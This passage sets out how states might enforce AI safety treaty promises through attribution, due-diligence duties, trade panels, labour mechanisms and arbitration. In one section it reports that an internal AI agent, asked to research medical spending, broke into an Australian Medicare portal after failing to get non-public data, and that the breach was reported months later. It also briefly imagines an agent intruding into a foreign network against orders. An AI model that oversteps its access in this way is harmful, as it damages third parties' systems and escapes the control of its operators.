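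But B does not automatically answer for everything D does. A can argue that D's conduct legally counts as B's own (attribution), or that B failed in a duty of its own. Which argument A needs depends on the wording of each promise. In the first promise of the invented treaty, B undertook to notify A of large training runs. If D did such a run and B sent no notice, B itself failed to do what it promised, and A does not have to show any connection between B's government and D.

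That promise may be stricter than B realised. It has no exception for runs B did not know about, so B could break it even if D had deceived B's government about the run. B would probably ask to add the words "of which it knows or ought to know". A should hesitate to accept them, because they would partly reward B for not looking into what its developers are doing, whereas a strict duty gives B a reason to find out.

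### When a company's acts count as the state's

The usual tests for attributing conduct to a state come from the 2001 articles on state responsibility by the International Law Commission, a body of legal experts that the United Nations General Assembly elects. The articles are not a treaty, but international courts treat most of their rules on attribution as customary law, which binds states without one. Four of these attribution rules matter for a developer.

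| Ground | When it applies | D in the invented dispute | What would change the answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| State organ (Article 4) | The actor is part of the state, such as a ministry, an army or a court | D is a private company | D is a laboratory inside B's defence ministry |
| Delegated public power (Article 5) | The law gives a company governmental authority, and the company is using it | D has no such authority | B lets D inspect and license other developers, though B would then answer only for that work |
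| Instructions, direction or control (Article 8) | The state ordered or controlled the particular conduct | B gave D a tax break and buys its services | B's army orders the training run and fixes its size |
| Later adoption (Article 11) | The state acknowledges the conduct and makes it its own | B's minister calls D a national champion | B takes over the finished model and continues the secret programme |

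A would probably argue hardest under Article 8, which sets a high threshold. In 1986 the International Court of Justice found that the United States had financed, trained and armed the contra rebels in Nicaragua. But it did not attribute the rebels' abuses to the United States, because nobody had shown that Washington had effective control of the operations in which they took place. The court applied the same test in 2007, in Bosnia's case against Serbia over the Srebrenica genocide.

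By that standard, subsidies, cheap electricity and government contracts would not make D's training run an act of B, nor would B's owning every share in D be enough alone. A would need to show something like a contract in which B's defence ministry ordered a run of 1.5 × 10^26 operations and told D to keep it secret. A contract for "the most capable model available" would leave the size of the run to D.

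The drafters did not have in mind an AI agent that disobeys its operator. Under Article 7, a state answers for its organs even when they exceed their authority or ignore instructions. If B's intelligence service ran an agent that broke into a foreign network against orders, a tribunal could hold B responsible by treating the agent as the service's tool. B's responsibility is less clear if a private contractor ran the agent for it. Article 7 does not cover people who merely act on a state's instructions, so the tribunal would have to ask whether the intrusion was part of the job or went clearly beyond it. No court seems to have decided such a case.

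To adopt private conduct as its own, a state must do more than approve of it afterwards. After militants seized the American embassy in Tehran in November 1979, the International Court of Justice did not treat the initial seizure as an act of Iran. The occupation became an act of Iran when Ayatollah Khomeini and other Iranian authorities endorsed it and decided to continue it. But the court also held Iran responsible for the first days, because Iran had done nothing to protect the embassy. A could similarly argue that B is responsible for failing to act, without proving that anyone in B's government directed D.

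### The duty to supervise

International lawyers call this a duty of due diligence. A state must take adequate measures to prevent others from causing a harm or breach, but it can meet the duty even if one occurs.

The most useful precedent comes from deep-sea mining. Under the United Nations Convention on the Law of the Sea, a company can explore the international seabed only if a state sponsors it, and the sponsor has a "responsibility to ensure" that the company follows the rules. Nauru, a small Pacific state, worried that an accident could leave it with costs it couldn't afford. The Seabed Disputes Chamber, part of the International Tribunal for the Law of the Sea, addressed sponsors' liability in an advisory opinion in February 2011.

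The chamber decided that "ensure" requires the sponsoring state to "exercise best possible efforts" and "do the utmost" to make the company comply, but does not make the state a guarantor. The state must pass suitable laws and enforce them, and a contract with the company is not enough. The standard of diligence can change with new scientific knowledge, and it is stricter for riskier activities. A sponsor must also act on plausible signs of danger when the science is still uncertain.

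The sponsor also has direct duties, such as making sure the company assesses the environmental impact of its work. The chamber held rich and poor sponsors to the same general standard, partly to stop companies from seeking lenient "sponsoring States of convenience". An AI treaty would face the same danger if a developer could move its training runs to the party with the fewest inspectors.

The International Court of Justice took a similar approach in its climate opinion of July 2025. It found that states have a customary duty to use due diligence to prevent significant harm to the climate system, and that the standard is stringent because the threat is serious. A state may breach this duty through its own failure to regulate private companies' emissions, without anyone having to attribute those emissions to the state.

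Neither opinion is binding, and neither concerns AI. The climate court could rely on decades of assessments by the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change that governments had accepted. No comparable agreement exists on the risks of AI models, so a tribunal would find it harder to determine how much care B owed. A would be safer relying on an express duty in the treaty than arguing that the customary duty extends to training runs.

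The redraft of the third promise contains such a duty, because each party "shall ensure" that developers keep appropriate safeguards. Given the seabed opinion, a tribunal would probably read those words as a duty to supervise. B could then win even if D had broken the safeguards rule. Suppose D gave B's inspectors false records showing that only 20 employees could copy the model's weights, when 400 could. If B had adequate laws and trained inspectors, found the deception in a routine check and made D fix it within a week, B probably did enough.

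B would struggle to defend itself if it had passed the same law but employed two inspectors for 60 data centres, or if a whistleblower had warned the regulator in April and nobody had visited D by June. Passing a law does not meet the duty unless the state also enforces it. In 2010, in a case about a pulp mill on the river between Argentina and Uruguay, the International Court of Justice required vigilance in enforcing rules against both private and public operators.

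States do lose such cases. In the 2016 South China Sea arbitration, the tribunal found that China knew its fishing boats were taking endangered species and giant clams and failed to stop them. China had refused to take part and rejected the award.

A victim can be left with nothing if the state was diligent. The seabed chamber acknowledged that when a mining company causes damage it cannot pay for, a sponsoring state that has met its duties does not have to cover the rest. The chamber suggested a trust fund to fill this gap. A wants D to test its model rather than pay compensation, so a procedure that puts pressure on D itself would be more useful to A.

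### A labour complaint that names one factory

The United States and Mexico created something close to this in the USMCA, the trade agreement that replaced NAFTA in July 2020. Its Rapid Response Labor Mechanism lets one government complain that a particular factory, mine or service business denies its workers the right to organise and bargain collectively. The procedure focuses on what happened at that site, whereas general USMCA panels judge a state's overall compliance. A parallel annex covers Canada and Mexico.

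| Step under the US–Mexico rules | Time allowed | What an AI version would need |
|---|---|---|
| A union or another petitioner submits evidence, and US agencies decide whether it is credible | 30 days | Staff who can assess technical tips |
| Washington asks Mexico to review the facility, and Mexico agrees or declines | 10 days | An agreed definition of the developers and data centres covered |
| Mexico investigates and tries to remedy the problem | 45 days from the request | A regulator with access to a developer's records |
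| If Mexico finds a denial of rights, the governments negotiate a remedy | 10 days | Standard remedies, such as repeating a test |
| A panel of three can seek to verify the facts at the site, and then rules | About 30 days for verification and 30 for the ruling | Panel members who understand AI, and rules on secrets |
| Washington gives notice before it imposes a penalty | 15 business days | A market that the developer cannot easily do without |

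Mexico is still the respondent, but the facility bears the penalty. The United States can withdraw tariff preferences from the facility's goods or impose other penalties on them, and after repeated violations it can refuse them entry. As soon as it requests a review, it can also delay the final settlement of customs accounts for those goods. This puts pressure on the exporter, which may have to pay more later, before anyone has proved a breach.

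The United States had used the mechanism more than 30 times by early 2025. Most cases ended with a remediation plan or another correction at the facility, and only a handful went to a panel. The first case concerned General Motors' plant in Silao, where the United States requested a review in May 2021. By August, workers had rejected their old collective contract in a more closely supervised vote, and in early 2022 they elected an independent union. The first case to reach a panel concerned the San Martín mine. In 2024, the panel decided that it had no jurisdiction over the long-running labour conflict there.

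The three governments had to review the USMCA in July 2026, but the review alone could not end the labour mechanism. The agreement runs until 2036 unless the parties amend it or one of them withdraws on six months' notice. If they do not all agree to extend it, they review it every year. The labour mechanism stays in force in the meantime, although the United States and Mexico can still bargain over it.

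An AI version would work best for a narrow duty that someone can check at one developer, such as D's duty to test the exact model it plans to release. The penalty needs more thought because D may export no goods, so A would have to suspend D's access to customers, cloud services or chips. If D had a hypothetical annual revenue of $10 billion, with 30 per cent of it from A, losing that market would cost D up to $3 billion a year. The threat is weak if D earns almost nothing in A or has published the model's weights for anyone to download.

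Governments may also write the rules to protect their own companies. Mexico can bring a claim about an American facility only if workers there are owed rights under an enforced order of the National Labor Relations Board, the US labour agency. The United States faces no equivalent restriction on claims about Mexican facilities. An AI treaty with the same imbalance would allow close scrutiny of developers in the weaker state but little scrutiny of those in the stronger one.

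### Contracts that let others take companies to arbitration

Companies can also accept arbitration themselves. Clothing brands did so after the Rana Plaza building in Bangladesh collapsed in April 2013, killing more than 1,100 people, many of them garment workers. They signed the Accord on Fire and Building Safety in Bangladesh with unions, and more than 200 brands eventually joined. The brands agreed to independent inspections, to make their suppliers carry out repairs by set deadlines, and to help make the repairs affordable.

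A complaint went first to a steering committee with equal numbers of brand and union representatives and a neutral chair from the International Labour Organization. Either side could then take the dispute to binding arbitration. The parties could ask national courts to enforce an award under the New York Convention, which about 170 states have joined. A state that wins an award against another state usually cannot enforce it through national courts in this way.

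In 2016 two international union federations, IndustriALL and UNI, brought two cases at the Permanent Court of Arbitration in The Hague. They accused two brands of failing to make their suppliers finish the repairs on time and of not doing enough to make the work affordable. The brands objected that the claims were inadmissible because the steering committee had not decided them first. In September 2017 the arbitrators rejected this objection because the unions had submitted their complaints to the committee, which had been unable to resolve them. The arbitrators kept the brands' names confidential but allowed the public to learn that the cases existed.

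Both cases ended in settlements, so the arbitrators never ruled on whether the brands had broken their promises. The terms of the first settlement, in December 2017, are secret. In the second, announced in January 2018, the brand agreed to pay $2 million for repairs at more than 150 factories, or roughly $13,000 per factory, and $300,000 into a fund for the unions' work with supply-chain workers.

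The White House Accord lacks several of the parts that made these claims possible, starting with a counterparty that can enforce the promises. An AI version would need one with the expertise and money to sue. Unions had members inside the factories, but the people at risk from an unsafe model may not be organised or know that they are at risk. A group of cloud customers, insurers or national safety institutes could sign on their behalf. The contract would also have to give an independent inspector access and set deadlines for fixing any faults the inspector found, because without them nobody could say that a developer was late.

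Many brands joined because the Rana Plaza disaster had made it damaging to refuse. Developers might accept similar terms in return for cheaper insurance or access to government contracts. But the contract would bind only the companies that signed it, so State A could not rely on it to stop a determined developer in B that had never signed.

### When the investor sues the state

Foreign investors can also use arbitration against a state that regulates a developer. Many investment treaties let them bring a claim against the host state without asking their own government to take up the case. If B stops D from releasing a model because A has complained, D's foreign shareholders may claim compensation from B.

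In *Artificial Intelligence Disputes in Investment Treaty Arbitrations*, Reza Eftekhar (2026), a legal adviser at the Iran–United States Claims Tribunal, describes how this could happen. Companies may invest in a country before it has any specific AI rules. If the government later adopts strict ones, they may claim it has frustrated their legitimate expectations and so denied them "fair and equitable treatment", a standard found in many investment treaties. An order to disclose an algorithm could lead to a claim of indirect expropriation if it destroyed most of the investment's value. A safety treaty that required tests of D's model, or inspections of its code, could lead to both kinds of claim.

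The fight over the chip maker Nexperia is the closest current example, though it concerns control of a supply chain, not AI safety. Nexperia is Dutch, but the Chinese company Wingtech has owned it since 2019. On 30 September 2025 the Dutch economy minister used an emergency law from 1952 to take the power to block or reverse Nexperia's decisions. In October an Amsterdam court imposed its own measures, after some of Nexperia's executives asked the court to investigate. China restricted exports of Nexperia's chips.

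In November 2025, after talks with China and the United States, the Dutch government suspended its order but did not revoke it (Orrick, *China's Anti-Foreign Sanctions Law in Action*, 2026).

Reports differ on when Wingtech's treaty claim became an arbitration. According to Wolters Kluwer's *A Crash Foretold?*, Wingtech had reportedly filed a notice under the China–Netherlands investment treaty, which started a six-month cooling-off period. By May 2026 it was claiming more than $8 billion, and legal experts thought full compensation unlikely, according to Techzine's *Wingtech demands billions from the Dutch due to Nexperia interference*. A case list from ICSID, the World Bank's centre for investment disputes, shows no such claim up to 28 July, but its case numbers have gaps, and Wingtech could have filed later or elsewhere. Turner (2026), in *Navigating Cross-border Disputes In The AI Industrial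 Revolution*, wrote on 3 December that Wingtech, Nexperia's owner, had initiated the arbitration and was seeking up to $8 billion. No award is publicly known.

Wolters Kluwer finds weaknesses in both the investor's claims and the Netherlands' defense. Expropriation normally requires a substantial loss of the investor's rights, and when the article appeared the minister had not blocked any specific decision. The unfair treatment claim looks more plausible, because the Netherlands stretched a law meant for war and similar emergencies. But the investor would need to show something like blatant disregard of Dutch law, not just a mistake in applying it. The treaty has no exception for national security, so the Netherlands might have to plead necessity, which requires a grave and imminent danger and no other way to meet it.

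The damages are harder to calculate because Wingtech lost control of Nexperia partly through the court's measures. A Dutch court is an organ of the state, so its acts are attributable to the Netherlands, as the minister's are. But Wingtech would still have to show that the court's measures broke the treaty, or separate the losses they caused from those caused by the minister's order.

Nexperia and Wingtech are suing each other in national courts. In November 2026 Nexperia sued Wingtech and its founder in the Netherlands, a claim Wingtech put at $2 billion, according to The Standard's *Nexperia sues Wingtech and its founder, demanding compensation for damages*. On 11 November the Amsterdam court ordered Wingtech and related parties to withdraw certain claims in China, with penalties of up to €300 million. Global Times' *Wingtech to appeal Dutch court's provisional ruling on Nexperia dispute*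 (2026), from Chinese state media, reports Wingtech's reply that the ruling has no legal effect in China.

B could face conflicting claims before two tribunals. Suppose investors from a third state, C, own 40 per cent of D, and a six-month pause for testing costs D an invented $2 billion. The investors might claim about $800 million from B under a treaty between B and C, while A would have a claim if B allowed the release. An investment tribunal would probably award money rather than order B to let D release the model, but the possible award could still discourage B from requiring the pause.

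A safety treaty can also help B defend itself. In 2016 an investment tribunal rejected Philip Morris's claim against Uruguay over rules on cigarette packets, relying partly on the World Health Organization's tobacco convention as evidence that the rules served public health. A and B could strengthen that defence by writing specific safety measures into their treaty, so that a pause for tests looked less like an arbitrary decision about one company. They could also agree that such measures do not breach the investment treaty between them, but they could not change C's treaty without C's consent.

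### The Australian portal incident

In June 2026 an internal OpenAI agent that lacked the usual safeguards of the company's public models broke into an Australian government website. OpenAI had asked it to research medical spending. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs the events from emails and text messages that the government released to parliament.

| Date, Australian time | Event |
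|---|---|
| 19 June | The agent fails to get non-public data from a national health institute, then hacks a statistics portal of Medicare, the public health insurance programme |
| By 12 August | OpenAI's security team records the incident during a review of past agent activity |
| 10 September | OpenAI emails a public address for security tips at Services Australia, the agency that runs the portal |
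| 11 September | The agency's staff find the email |
| 15 September | They confirm the vulnerability |
| 19 September | The prime minister's office and the national cyber security authorities have been informed |
| 24 September | Australia announces the breach |

OpenAI sent the email 83 days after the breach and 29 days after its own team had recorded the incident. The agent had read parts of internal program files and settings, obtained a list of files, and created a small test file on the server. OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had reached patient records or personal information.

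In a case between states, Australia's most obvious opponent would have been the United States, where OpenAI is based. But Australia would almost certainly have failed to attribute the intrusion to the United States, because OpenAI is a private company, there is no public evidence that the US government directed the agent, and the government did not adopt the intrusion as its own.

A claim that the United States had failed to supervise OpenAI would have fared little better. The two states have no treaty that requires them to control AI agents or report such breaches. International law forbids a state from knowingly allowing others to use its territory to harm another state's rights, as the International Court of Justice held in 1949 in a dispute over mines in Albanian waters. But governments disagree about how far that duty applies to computer intrusions. No public evidence suggests that American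 officials knew about this intrusion in time to stop it, and the damage was small. The United States also had not agreed to let a tribunal hear such a claim.

Australia had a better chance against OpenAI in its own courts. Unauthorised access to restricted data is a crime there, and officials were considering referring the case to the police, according to Dünya's *OpenAI ajanı devlet portalına girdi*. A prosecutor would have to prove that a person or the company had the state of mind the offence requires. OpenAI would probably argue that it lacked intent, since it said its models "took actions we did not intend", as quoted in Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026). In a civil claim, the government could seek the cost of its investigation and repairs, but it would be difficult to put a monetary value on the harm that worried it most, a three-month delay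 in learning of the breach.

In theory, OpenAI might also have brought a claim against Australia under an investment treaty if Australia had banned its agents. The free trade agreement between Australia and the United States does not let investors take the host state to arbitration, so OpenAI would have needed to rely on Australia's treaty with another country and to have a real investment that the treaty covered.

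Australia responded through political channels and its own agencies. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese complained to OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, about the breach and the delay. The government set up a taskforce and a forensic investigation with help from the Australian Signals Directorate, its electronic intelligence and cyber security agency. It also planned to move the portal's data to a better-protected platform, according to Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal*. By 1 December, ministers were planning AI safety legislation for 2027, and no claim against OpenAI or the United States had become public.

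The first official account may also have been too reassuring. In September, Deputy Prime Minister Richard Marles said the agents' contacts with three other Australian sites, including the health institute's, appeared "entirely normal", Information Age reported. The later timeline describes a failed attempt to get non-public data from that institute.

A treaty could have made the delay a breach, depending on when its reporting deadline started. If it had required each state to report an intrusion by one of its developers within three days of the developer discovering it, the deadline would have passed by 15 August at the latest. The United States would then have been in breach even if OpenAI had told it nothing. If the three days had started when the government discovered the intrusion, the United States could have avoided a breach by not finding out. To prevent this, the treaty would also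 have had to require a domestic law obliging OpenAI to report intrusions to the government.

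## Bringing a state complaint before a trade panel

Even if a treaty had made the United States answerable for a late report, Australia would have needed a forum for its complaint. Trade law is the obvious model, because governments have accepted binding rulings there more readily than in most other fields. The World Trade Organization (WTO) has 166 members and sets rules on goods, services and intellectual property. A respondent cannot stop the WTO from setting up a panel to judge an alleged breach, but if it loses, it can often keep the ruling from taking effect.

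### From consultations to a report

A complainant begins with a written request for consultations. The other state has 10 days to reply and 30 days to begin consultations. If 60 days pass without a settlement, the complainant may request a panel. The panel can decide only the matters raised in that second request, so the complainant should draft it carefully. If A complained about D's missing notice and later learned that D had also skipped its tests, the same panel could not rule on the tests.

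The request for a panel goes to the Dispute Settlement Body, where all WTO members sit. Under the pre-1995 trade system, a respondent could block a panel because the decision needed everyone's agreement. Now members set up the panel unless all of them, including the complainant, agree not to. A respondent can object once, which delays the panel until the next meeting. Members adopt the panel's report under the same rule, and adoption makes it binding.

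The respondent also gains little by refusing to agree on panellists, because after 20 days either side can ask the WTO's Director-General to choose them. The panel then takes two rounds of written submissions, holds two meetings with the parties, sends them an interim report for comment and issues a final one. In a case that the European Union brought against China, the panel's working procedures, annexed to its report, required nearly all evidence by the first meeting. They allowed later evidence only for a good reason or to answer something the other side had raised. A would therefore need most of its proof before it had heard B's full reply.

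The table compares the legal limits with rough figures for recent practice and with the EU's case, which had the WTO number DS611.

| Step | Limit in the rules | Common in practice | EU against China |
|---|---|---|---|
| Consultations | 60 days before a panel request | Several months | 292 days |
| Setting up the panel | The second meeting that considers the request | One to two months | 51 days |
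| Appointing panellists | 20 days to agree, then 10 for the Director-General | One to three months | At work within 97 days |
| Submissions, meetings and report | Six months from appointment, or three if urgent | A year and a half to two years | About 25 months after members set up the panel |
| Appeal | 60 days, at most 90 | No working Appellate Body since 2019 | 90 days, by arbitration |

A state that loses gets a "reasonable period" to comply. If an arbitrator sets the period, the guideline is a maximum of 15 months. If the two sides then disagree about whether the new measures comply, a compliance panel, made up of the original panellists if they are available, has 90 days to decide. In practice, these reviews often take more than a year. The winning state can normally retaliate only after the review.

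### An appeal that nobody can hear

The Appellate Body should have seven members, three of whom hear each appeal. The United States vetoed new appointments, accusing the body of exceeding its powers and missing its deadlines. *The Multi-Party Interim Appeal Arbitration Arrangement* (Okim and Akpamgbo, 2025) attributes gridlock across the system to these vetoes. Since December 2019 the body has had too few members to hear a new appeal, and since late 2020 it has had none.

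A losing state can still file an appeal, and members cannot adopt a panel report while an appeal is pending. With nobody to hear the appeal, it stays pending indefinitely. Trade lawyers call this appealing "into the void". Indonesia did this in December 2022, days after a panel ruled against its ban on exporting nickel ore.

Some members have agreed not to do this to each other. In April 2020 they set up the Multi-Party Interim Appeal Arbitration Arrangement (MPIA), which relies on a WTO rule that lets two members arbitrate a dispute. If either side wants to appeal, it asks the panel to suspend its work shortly before the report goes to the other members. Three arbitrators from a standing pool of ten then review the legal questions and aim to finish within 90 days. Their award binds the parties without a vote by the membership.

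Global Affairs Canada's *Joint statement by WTO Members participating in the MPIA* (2026) listed 34 participants on 28 March, or 61 WTO members counting the EU's 27 states separately. They include China, the EU, Japan and the United Kingdom, but not the United States or India. In October 2025, the arrangement's 58 members accounted for 59.5 per cent of world trade, according to Alchempro's *EU welcomes Vietnam to WTO's alternative arbitration arrangement* (2025).

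Reform of the main system has gone less well. In 2022 WTO members promised a fully functioning dispute system by 2024, but missed that date. Sumana and Van den Bossche (2025), in *The MPIA and the Future of WTO Dispute Settlement*, expect the Appellate Body to remain out of action for years, and members do not seem to have agreed to restore it since. Panels continue to work, and the United States still takes part in some of their cases. In July 2026 it answered a panel's questions as a third party in China's complaint about European duties on electric cars (USTR, *U.S. Responses to Panel Questions to Third Parties*, 2026).

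If A and B borrowed this system, they would need to know whether both belonged to the MPIA. China and the United Kingdom both do, so a ruling between them could become final within about three months of an appeal. The United States does not, so if it were in a dispute with China, whichever lost could keep the ruling from becoming final by appealing.

### How the EU proved an unwritten policy

DS611 is relevant to AI because the EU had to prove that China had a policy that no Chinese law set out. The case concerned patents on technology that manufacturers must use to meet a common standard, such as one for mobile phones. Patent owners and manufacturers often litigate licence fees in several countries at once, and one side may ask a court for an anti-suit injunction, which forbids the other to sue or enforce a judgment abroad. Chinese courts issued these injunctions against patent owners in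 five cases, the first in August 2020, and threatened daily fines for disobedience.

The EU requested consultations on 18 February 2022 and a panel on 7 December, according to JD Supra. It challenged the five orders, but its main target was the policy it saw behind them. Under the award, WTO's *China* (2025), the EU had to prove the exact content of the policy, that it was attributable to China, and that it applied generally and to future cases. The arbitrators acknowledged that the evidentiary burden for proving an unwritten measure is high.

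China did not contest attribution. To prove the rest, the EU pointed to the timing and similar reasoning of the five orders. It also showed that China's Supreme People's Court had promoted several of them as "typical cases" for other courts to follow, and that the Standing Committee of the National People's Congress, the legislature's permanent body, had endorsed the court's work. China replied that this supposed policy had no content beyond the laws and rulings the EU cited as evidence. The panel and the arbitrators disagreed because the documents showed a shared objective and created expectations among courts and companies about future cases.

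State A could build a similar case if State B's regulator had ignored five large training runs, published a circular praising its own restraint, and told local officials to ignore such runs too. But the EU's evidence was available because Chinese authorities wanted other courts to follow the example. A government that quietly tells developers not to report their runs has strong reason to avoid creating such evidence.

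The EU had also asked China directly for information under a transparency article in TRIPS, the WTO agreement on intellectual property. It sent written questions about China's rules and requested particular court decisions. By the EU's account, China replied that it had no obligation to answer the questions. China said that the decisions ought to be on a public website, but the EU could not find them there. China IPR's *China's ASI Strategic Retreat and WTO Compliance* (2026) takes the middle view that earlier decisions were partly visible but not reliably accessible.

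The panel found that China should have been ready to answer one question, which in effect asked what kind of measure a set of Supreme People's Court provisions was. China did not appeal that finding. The panel did not rule on the EU's claim about access to specific decisions because it held that the claim fell outside its terms of reference. A state that is refused evidence can therefore get a ruling on the refusal only if the panel has the power to make one. If a state refuses to provide evidence during the case itself, WTO panels may draw adverse inferences from the refusal.

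On 21 February 2025 the panel gave the parties its report. It accepted that the policy existed but rejected the EU's main claims, because in its view TRIPS required China only to protect patents within its own legal system. The EU appealed on 22 April, and China appealed other points six days later. To save time, the arbitrators told both sides not to repeat what was already in the record, set guidelines on length and held an online meeting to narrow the issues. They heard the parties on 4 and 5 June and issued their award on 21 July, 90 days after the EU's appeal.

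The arbitrators reversed the panel on the central point. TRIPS requires members to "give effect" to its rules. Wolters Kluwer's *The WTO arbitration decision against China* explains that the arbitrators read this as a duty not to frustrate other members' protection of patents in their own territories. On that reading, the policy violated patent owners' exclusive rights and their right to conclude licences. The EU lost two other claims about patent enforcement.

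*WTO arbitration on China's standard patents policy threatens TRIPS balance* (2026), published by the South Centre, an intergovernmental body of developing countries, criticises the award for departing from the established reading of "give effect" and for narrowing national autonomy. The criticism also matters for drafters of AI agreements. If A and B promised to "give effect" to a safety treaty, a tribunal might read those words as creating a duty that neither government had discussed, namely not to undermine the other's testing rules. A and B should therefore state in the agreement whether they have that duty.

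The arbitrators declined to rule on the five individual orders, partly because the orders had expired. They recommended that China bring the offending measures into line with TRIPS, according to Third World Network. WTO remedies normally concern future conduct and do not compensate for past losses, which would be a serious limit for A. D's disputed training period ended on 29 May, so a panel with the same powers might tell B to send notice next time and do nothing about the model D had already trained.

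The EU waited three years and five months from its request for consultations to the award. A patent owner might still benefit from a ruling after that long, because a patent can last 20 years, but an AI developer could have replaced the model in dispute several times in that time.

### Panels under regional trade agreements

Two states that find the WTO too slow can write their own dispute procedure into a trade agreement. Claussen, Elsig and Polanco (2025), in *The Future of Trade Agreement Dispute Settlement Provisions*, report that 46 per cent of the 727 trade agreements in one dataset provide for arbitration. Before 2020, there had been fewer than twenty disputes between states outside the WTO. The USMCA's general panels, which are separate from its labour mechanism for single factories, are one such procedure. Another is in the EU–Australia agreement, which negotiators finished in March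 2026 but which is not yet in force. Australia's foreign ministry (DFAT) has published the draft chapter as *Dispute Settlement* (2026).

| | USMCA general panel | EU–Australia panel |
|---|---|---|
| Earliest panel request if talks fail | 75 days after the request for consultations | 40 days, or 15 if urgent |
| Size | Five, unless the parties agree on three | Three |
| Chair | By agreement, or chosen by the side that wins a draw | By agreement, or drawn by lot from a list of neutral candidates |
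| Other members | Each side picks two citizens of the other side | By agreement, or each side picks one from its own list |
| If a party stalls | A draw from the roster fills its seats | The complainant's side draws a name from the other's list |
| First version of the report | 150 days, at most 180 | 110 days, at most 140 |
| Final report | 30 days later | 30 days later, at most 60 |

Neither the USMCA nor the EU-Australia agreement has an appeal court that a losing state could keep without judges. Whether the procedure works at all depends on the rules on stalling. Under NAFTA, the USMCA's predecessor, Mexico tried from 2000 to bring a complaint about access to the American sugar market, but the United States kept a panel from forming. If the EU and Australia fail to agree on the lists of candidates for a panel, lots are drawn under the rules annexed to the dispute settlement chapter.

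A and B could copy other parts of the EU–Australia text. Both sides must answer a panel's requests for information "promptly and fully", and the panel may consult experts. A complainant with similar rights under two agreements must choose one, and may use the other only if procedural or jurisdictional reasons prevent the first panel from making findings. If the parties disagree about compliance, the original panel gives a provisional decision within 40 days and a final one 20 days later.

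In practice, cases can still take a long time. In its dispute with Mexico over genetically modified corn, the United States requested a USMCA panel in August 2023 and received the final report in December 2024. Nobody has yet tested the EU–Australia timetable.

Even the fastest version of that timetable might be too slow for A. Urgent cases include those about goods or services that quickly lose their value, and the wording leaves room for others. If a panel accepted that D's release was urgent, most of its deadlines would halve. Suppose A requested consultations on 1 June, the panellists accepted at once and nobody asked for an extension:

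15 days of consultations + 10 to seek agreement on the panel + 5 to appoint it + 15 before it formally begins + 55 for the interim report + 15 for the final one = 115 days

The report would be due on 24 September, more than three weeks after D's planned release. Under the ordinary deadlines, it would take 210 days and arrive on 28 December. The panel could finish early, but A could not count on it.

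### What the AI clauses promise

A trade panel could hardly hear A's complaint today. WTO panels decide claims under the WTO agreements, which contain no duty to report training runs or test models before release. A panel under a regional agreement applies that agreement, so it cannot automatically rule on a safety promise made in another one. A complainant needs a trade agreement that contains both an AI safety promise and a dispute chapter covering that promise. By one count that Claussen and colleagues cite, more than half of trade agreements that provide for arbitration exclude at least one subject from it.

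Several digital trade agreements mention AI. Under the Digital Economy Partnership Agreement (DEPA), which Chile, New Zealand and Singapore signed in 2020 and South Korea later joined, the parties "shall endeavour to promote" frameworks for trusted, safe and responsible use of AI. This duty is legally binding but weak. A party could probably comply by publishing voluntary guidance and sending officials to a few conferences. DEPA sets no test or threshold and does not require a party to stop a dangerous release.

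DEPA's dispute chapter seems to cover this clause. An annex excludes four other articles from the chapter, including those on moving data across borders and on where companies must keep their servers. The parties thus exempted some of their firmer commercial promises from arbitration but not the soft promise on AI. A complainant could in principle win against a party that had done nothing about AI governance, but it would gain little from a ruling that the other side should try.

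In their 2022 digital economy agreement, the United Kingdom and Singapore similarly recognise the value of AI governance frameworks and undertake to cooperate and to take international principles into account. The agreement amends their free trade agreement, so the dispute chapter of the free trade agreement appears to apply unless a provision excludes it. But a panel could not interpret a promise to cooperate on AI policy as a duty to test a particular model.

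States could write firmer terms. The EU–Australia chapter lets a complainant suspend trade benefits over certain breaches of labour commitments, and over conduct that materially defeats the object and purpose of the Paris Agreement on climate change. So negotiators can bring an outside treaty into a trade agreement's dispute system. A and B could include a clause requiring each to carry out the AI safety treaty, and a trade panel could then rule on a missing notice. The remedy would fit less well, because the chapter limits any suspension to the level of trade benefits lost, and D's secret training run might have cost A's exporters nothing.

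### When the safety rule is the alleged breach

Trade panels are more likely to hear complaints that a state's AI safety rule unfairly keeps out foreign products. Suppose A requires its own institute to test every foreign model for six weeks before release but lets domestic developers test themselves. B could complain under the WTO's services agreement that A treats D worse than D's competitors in A. B would first have to show that A had opened the relevant service sector to foreign suppliers. This can be difficult because many governments listed their commitments in the 1990s, long before anyone sold access to AI models.

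A could answer that the agreement allows the tests because they are necessary to maintain public order or protect human life or health. It would also have to show that it does not discriminate arbitrarily. The United States failed to show this in 2005, when it defended its ban on online gambling against a complaint by Antigua and Barbuda. The Appellate Body accepted that the ban served to protect public morals, but found that the United States had not shown that it applied the ban equally to domestic companies taking bets on horse races. A would have a much better defence if its institute tested domestic and foreign models alike.

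Rules on access to code could cause another dispute. The USMCA bars its parties from demanding a foreign company's source code as a condition of selling its software, though a regulator may require access for a specific investigation or inspection. That exception would probably cover an order to hand over code after a security incident, but probably not a rule that every developer must deposit its code before release. It is unclear whether a model's weights count as source code, since training produces them and no programmer writes them.

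### Who judges a claim of national security

The respondent in any of these cases could argue that its measure protects national security. The WTO's agreement on goods lets a state take action "which it considers necessary" for its essential security interests if the action relates to nuclear materials, relates to the arms trade or military supplies, or is taken in time of "war or other emergency in international relations". The services agreement has a similar exception. If the state alone decides whether the exception applies, the panel has almost nothing left to review.

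A panel first ruled on this question in April 2019, in *Russia – Traffic in Transit*. Ukraine had complained about Russian restrictions on goods crossing Russia on their way to Kazakhstan and Kyrgyzstan. Russia argued that the panel lost jurisdiction once Russia invoked the exception. The United States, as a third party, argued that the words "which it considers" leave the judgement entirely to the state, so a panel can only record that the state has invoked the exception.

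The panel rejected both arguments. It read "which it considers" as covering the necessity of the action, but not the existence of the three situations. The panel could therefore decide, as a question of fact, whether there was an emergency in international relations. A state may largely define its own essential security interests, but it must do so in good faith, and the measure must have at least a plausible connection to them. Russia won because its relations with Ukraine since 2014 plainly amounted to such an emergency.

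The United States has not accepted that reading. In December 2022, panels ruled against its steel and aluminium tariffs, finding that global overproduction was not the kind of emergency the exception covers. The United States appealed to the WTO's Appellate Body, which had no members to hear the case, and this blocked the rulings from taking effect. It also rejected the reading when China complained that month about American export controls on advanced chips, which limit the computing power available to Chinese developers. That complaint apparently did not go beyond consultations.

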